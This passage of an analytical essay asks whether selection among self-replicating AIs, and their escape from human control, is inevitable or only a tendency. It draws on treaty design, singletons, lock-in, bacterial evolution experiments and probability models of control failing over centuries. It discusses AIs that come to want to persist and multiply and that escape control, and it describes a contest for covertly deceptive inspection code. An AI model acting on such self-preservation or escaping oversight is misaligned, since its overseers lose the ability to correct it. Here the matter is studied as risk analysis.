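Regulators could slow selection by setting a minimum time between generations, and they wouldn't need to know which traits are dangerous. At one generation a year, even a variant with a 10% advantage would need 72 years to grow from one in 1,000 to half the population. Regulators would still have to define a generation, since companies could relabel a new model as an update.

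Assadi describes a licensing system that worked without an outside authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

Cheating was difficult because a boat in the wrong place got in someone's way. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity, so licences could work fairly well for the biggest models. They would work much worse for small models on household devices, where people are unlikely to notice an extra copy.

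States have cooperated too. They greatly reduced the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds building weapons illegally. Such incentives work best when breaking the rules brings only a modest advantage.

Promises are hard to trust when one side has a large advantage. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country now has more resources, and nothing stops it from demanding a larger share. An agreement to divide the world's AI chips would have the same problem.

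One remedy is for each country to deposit money in advance and forfeit it if caught cheating. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi suggests it could work more widely. If cheating were worth $10 billion and inspectors caught half of all cheats, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion to deter cheating. No deposit would be large enough if cheating could win a country control of the world.

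Countries might instead build machines together to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide cheating in the software. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants wrote inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest while secretly helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes. The code of a large neural network is even harder to read, which is one reason Assadi doubts the common view that advanced AIs could easily prove their intentions to each other.

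In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for acting earlier, by not building AGI or superintelligence at all and developing other kinds of AI instead. This would prevent a population of superintelligent AIs from forming, so nobody would have to control how it evolved. But it would also require people to give up the most, which would increase the temptation to break an agreement not to build these systems.

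Partial agreements have a better chance if they slow growth very little. By the previous section's figures, a group of countries that gives up 1% of its growth falls only slightly behind an unrestricted rival, even after the rival has grown 1,000-fold. Safety rules with that small an effect could therefore survive for a long time even if some countries refused to adopt them.

### What stopping selection would cost

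Competition between states can help correct bad policies. Bostrom notes that if one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people can leave, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. With a singleton, he writes, "all the eggs are in one basket": a bad one would have no neighbours, so it would lack these checks.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, worries that a worldwide totalitarian state could last because its people would never see a better society and its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them stay in power. Hanson adds that organisations tend to decay with age, as software and legal systems do, and that a world government would have no younger rivals to replace it.

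Exact copying would preserve bad values too. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to lock in their views, slavery might still be legal everywhere. People today probably hold some views that their descendants would find as shocking as we find slavery, but we can't tell which ones. A singleton could allow moral progress by letting its inhabitants revise its goals, but then the goals could drift or a faction could capture them. No design can block every bad change and allow every good one unless someone already knows which changes are good.

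The tools that could make a singleton permanently stable include surveillance and, in Bostrom's account, mind control. Whoever held them first could use them against political opponents as easily as against dangerous AIs. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent, although Bostrom notes that trying to stop one from forming could be dangerous too.

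A singleton could reduce some of these dangers by enforcing only a few rules, such as limits on self-replication, and by preserving a variety of societies. People could still compare ways of living and move between them. But they would have to trust it not to extend its powers, since by definition nobody could force it to stop.

Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising than a world government. States that agree to limit AI reproduction can change the terms if the limits turn out to be mistaken, and each keeps some power to resist the others. But because they remain independent, any of them can also leave, which makes the agreement less able to hold selection back for long.

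## How to tell an inevitable outcome from a tendency

An agreement that any state can leave may hold for decades, but few people would expect it to last forever. This suggests that selection among AIs is hard to stop. The claim that it cannot be prevented indefinitely is much stronger and needs stronger evidence.

To show that evolutionary goals are inevitable for AI, one would have to show that they emerge from a wide range of starting points, such as different designs and different first developers, and despite attempts to prevent them. They would also have to emerge within a stated time, because a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. An outcome that follows from many starting points but that people can prevent is a tendency, as defined earlier. An ice cube in a warm room, for example, will melt within a few hours whatever its shape, but only if nobody moves it to a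 freezer.

Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on who is trying to prevent it. A company may say that if it doesn't build a risky system, someone else will. Even if this is true, it shows only that one company's withdrawal would make no difference. An agreement between all the companies might still prevent the system from being built.

### Replaying the tape of life

Biologists have long disagreed about whether evolution's outcomes are inevitable. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point and letting it run again. He doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. He thought evolution depends on contingency, meaning that small events along the way can change everything that follows.

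Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould gave two versions of his thought experiment about replaying the history of life. In one, the replay starts from exactly the same state, so any difference in the result comes from chance. In the other, a small detail differs at the start. An inevitable outcome would have to appear in both versions.

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues nearly the opposite, that something very like a human was bound to evolve. His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes the ancestors of birds. Some single-celled organisms have a camera-like eye.

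Such lists omit the lineages that could have evolved a trait but didn't. If a trait evolved four times, it matters whether four lineages had the opportunity or four thousand. Blount and his co-authors note that one could also list animals with no counterpart elsewhere, such as elephants, chameleons and octopuses. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its birds evolved into kiwis and moas, which look nothing like the mammals on the continents.

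It is also unclear how similar two results must be to count as the same. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, evolved separately to dig grubs out of wood, and they do it with different body parts. The woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment similar to replaying the history of life on a small scale. He started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can revive later.

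Fitness rose in all 12 populations. Researchers measure it by mixing evolved bacteria with a reference strain and comparing how fast each grows. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested nine of the populations and found that average fitness had risen by another 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. This was slightly more than the 3.9% they expected from a formula fitted to earlier data:

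*w* = (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095,

where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor after *t* generations.

An outcome can be inevitable according to a formula and still be too far away to matter. This formula has no upper limit, so it implies that fitness will eventually pass any given level. But it gives a fitness of about 1.7 times the ancestor's after 60,000 generations and only about 2.3 times after a million. Reaching three times the ancestor's fitness would take roughly 20 million generations, or about 8,400 years at the laboratory's pace.

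Higher fitness also means only that the newer bacteria outcompete the older ones. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The liquid contains a little glucose, the bacteria's usual food, and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Any bacterium that could eat the citrate would have a large new food supply. Yet for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations evolved this ability, although each had gone through billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population contained a few citrate users. Their descendants became better at using citrate, and the population grew several times larger. None of the other 11 had evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

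One explanation was that the bacteria's ability to use citrate required a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time. The other was that it depended on earlier mutations. Blount and his colleagues tested this by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again (*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, 2011). If the first explanation were right, old samples would produce citrate users as often as recent ones.

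| Replay experiment | New citrate users | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|
| 72 populations, evolving for about 3,700 generations | 4 | 30,500 |
| 340 plates of bacteria | 5 | 32,000 |
| 2,800 larger cultures, spread on plates | 8 | 20,000 |

No sample from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate user in any of the experiments. If samples of all ages had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of a pattern this strong would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The ability to use citrate therefore depended on the population's earlier history. That history didn't guarantee the ability, since only 4 of the 30 replay populations started from generation 30,500 or later evolved it.

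The order of events mattered too. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) studied why the ability to use citrate took so long to appear in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. It would have given the ancestor a slight advantage, but early on, bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate users. Those improvements then made the ability harmful, until further mutations made it useful again.

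Some bacteria in the same population never evolved the ability to use citrate. They lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. This history alone doesn't show that their extinction was inevitable. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) restarted 20 copies of the population from a sample frozen 500 generations before the extinction. After another 500 generations, both types were still present in all 20.

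Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result depended on history but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability by picking up DNA from other bacteria. He is right that a trait can be rare in one experiment and common in nature, which is a reason to be careful about calling a trait impossible. But it doesn't show that any particular population was bound to evolve the trait.

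*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) raises a different objection. Their team selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. The trait took 30,000 generations to evolve in Lenski's experiment, and much of that delay may be due to his procedure, which gave the bacteria less than a day with the citrate before the next transfer. The time a species takes to evolve a trait can therefore depend on what the experimenter selects for.

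### Is a drive to survive more like fitness or citrate?

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that overall fitness was often repeatable, while the traits and mutations behind it varied more. Populations with different starting points can also reach similar fitness. In one experiment, researchers moved bacteria from all 12 of Lenski's populations to a different sugar, maltose, after 2,000 generations. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but was much more similar after another 1,000 generations.

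The population claim about AI, that good replicators become common, resembles the claim that fitness rises. It should hold from many starting points as long as AIs meet Lewontin's conditions. The content claim is about a particular trait, an AI's desire to persist or multiply. That desire could appear reliably, like the increase in cell size in all 12 populations, or rarely, like citrate use, which appeared in only one.

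Bacteria have no goals, so these experiments can't settle whether evolutionary goals are inevitable in AIs or only a tendency. There is some reason to expect AIs to be alike, because survival and resources are useful for many different goals, and many AIs share base models, training data and methods. In nature, close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones. But AIs could also spread in different ways, much as woodpeckers and aye-ayes find grubs in different ways, so successful replicators needn't all want to multiply.

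However, a trait that is unlikely to appear in any one population can be almost certain to appear in at least one of many, and one may be enough to cause harm. If each of 100 independent populations of AIs had a 1 in 12 chance of producing a dangerous replicator, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%.

### When small risks add up to certainty

An outcome that is unlikely in any one century can become almost certain over many. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each century that people lose control of AI reproduction for good. The probability that they keep control through *n* centuries is then 0.99ⁿ. After 100 centuries this is about 0.37, so the chance that they have lost control is about 63%. After 1,000 centuries, that chance is 99.996%.

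If the chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the total can't exceed

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

however long people wait. In this case, control will probably last forever.

Failure can be inevitable even if the risk keeps falling. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of these chances grows without limit, and failure is certain in the end. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of having failed reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰ centuries.

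| Chance of failure in each century | After 100 centuries | After 1,000 centuries | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Certain |
| 1% divided by the number of the century | 5.1% | 7.2% | Certain |
| 1%, halving every century | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If failure is never certain in any one century, it is certain in the long run only if the chances for each century add up to infinity. Whether failure is certain eventually therefore depends on how fast the risk falls. Someone who says that AI will escape control given enough time has to explain why people, or the AIs that help them, won't get better at preventing it quickly enough.

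Either pattern is plausible. Every new generation of AI could bring new ways to escape, which might keep the risk constant or even raise it. But a civilisation that had survived a thousand years of advanced AI would probably have good defences and face few surprises. Nobody has data on which pattern is right, and that determines whether the outcome has a 2% chance or is certain.

### Early choices that last

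In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues against the common view that present choices about AI hardly matter in the very long run because later events will erase their effects. He accepts that history so far has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot.

Advanced technology could remove the causes of much of the flux. Besides the AI-run institutions discussed earlier, MacAskill thinks much longer lives or the ability to design new minds could keep the same values in power. He also thinks new inventions and invasions could stop upsetting the balance of power. He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as a variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

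Those in power could lock in their position without having a permanent solution at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years. It uses that time to make another 20 years very likely, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a regime would last forever also depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage. Its chance of lasting through seven stages, or 1,270 years, is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Its chance of lasting through 17 stages, or about 1.3 million years, is about 17%. It would still be certain to fall eventually, because the risk per stage stays the same. If that risk instead halved at each stage, the total risk would stay below 20%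 forever.

MacAskill offers stronger evidence that people will try to entrench their power than that they will succeed. Three of the rulers he mentions, Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, purged their opponents, yet none of their regimes survived the 20th century. He replies that they lacked the technology, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

If he is right, an outcome can be open now and close to inevitable later. An AI population that established itself before anyone could remove it might last indefinitely, and so might effective limits on AI reproduction if they came first. He also warns that the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists, because a group that is far enough ahead can develop that technology later. If settled star systems are easy to defend, even a short version of Hanson's race to the frontier would have lasting effects.

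### Predictions that make themselves true

MacAskill notes that people entrench their power partly because others want power too. Even someone with good intentions may think it reckless to give a fascist regime the chance to take over. If everyone reasons this way, each has good reason to fear the others, even if none of them wanted a struggle.

Beliefs about AI can work in the same way. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test a new system carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gains 10. If both race, each gains 4. If only one races, it gains 7 and the careful one gains nothing. When a developer thinks its rival will race with probability *q*, it expects

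10(1 − *q*) from being careful, and 7(1 − *q*) + 4*q* from racing.

Being careful is better when *q* is below 3/7, or about 43%. A developer that sees a 30% chance of the other racing expects a payoff of 7 from being careful and 6.1 from racing, so it is careful. At 60%, it expects 4 from being careful and 5.2 from racing, so it races. Either expectation is self-fulfilling when both developers share it. If both expect a race, both race, and the race seems to have been inevitable, even though both would have been careful if they had expected restraint.

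Telling both developers that a race is inevitable could therefore cause one. Inspections that let each developer see what the other was doing could prevent a race without changing the rewards.

This wouldn't work if the reward for racing alone were 12 instead of 7. A developer would then do better by racing no matter what it expected its rival to do, so changing its beliefs would make no difference. Someone would have to change the rewards, for example with a tax or an enforceable treaty. One can tell the two cases apart by asking whether a developer would still race if it were sure nobody else would. Real developers may disagree about the answer, and some may want to be first for reasons unrelated to their rivals.

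Belief in inevitability can also affect how hard people try. If the risk of losing control is a constant 1% per century, control has an even chance of lasting about 69 centuries. If people decided that failure was certain and cut back on safety, the risk might rise to 5%, and control would have an even chance of lasting only about 14. Control would fail eventually at either rate, but their belief would have brought the failure thousands of years closer.

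People may also prevent an outcome because it was predicted. If enough companies and governments followed Hendrycks's advice to reduce competition, the selfish AIs he expects might never appear, but that wouldn't show he had been wrong about the tendency.
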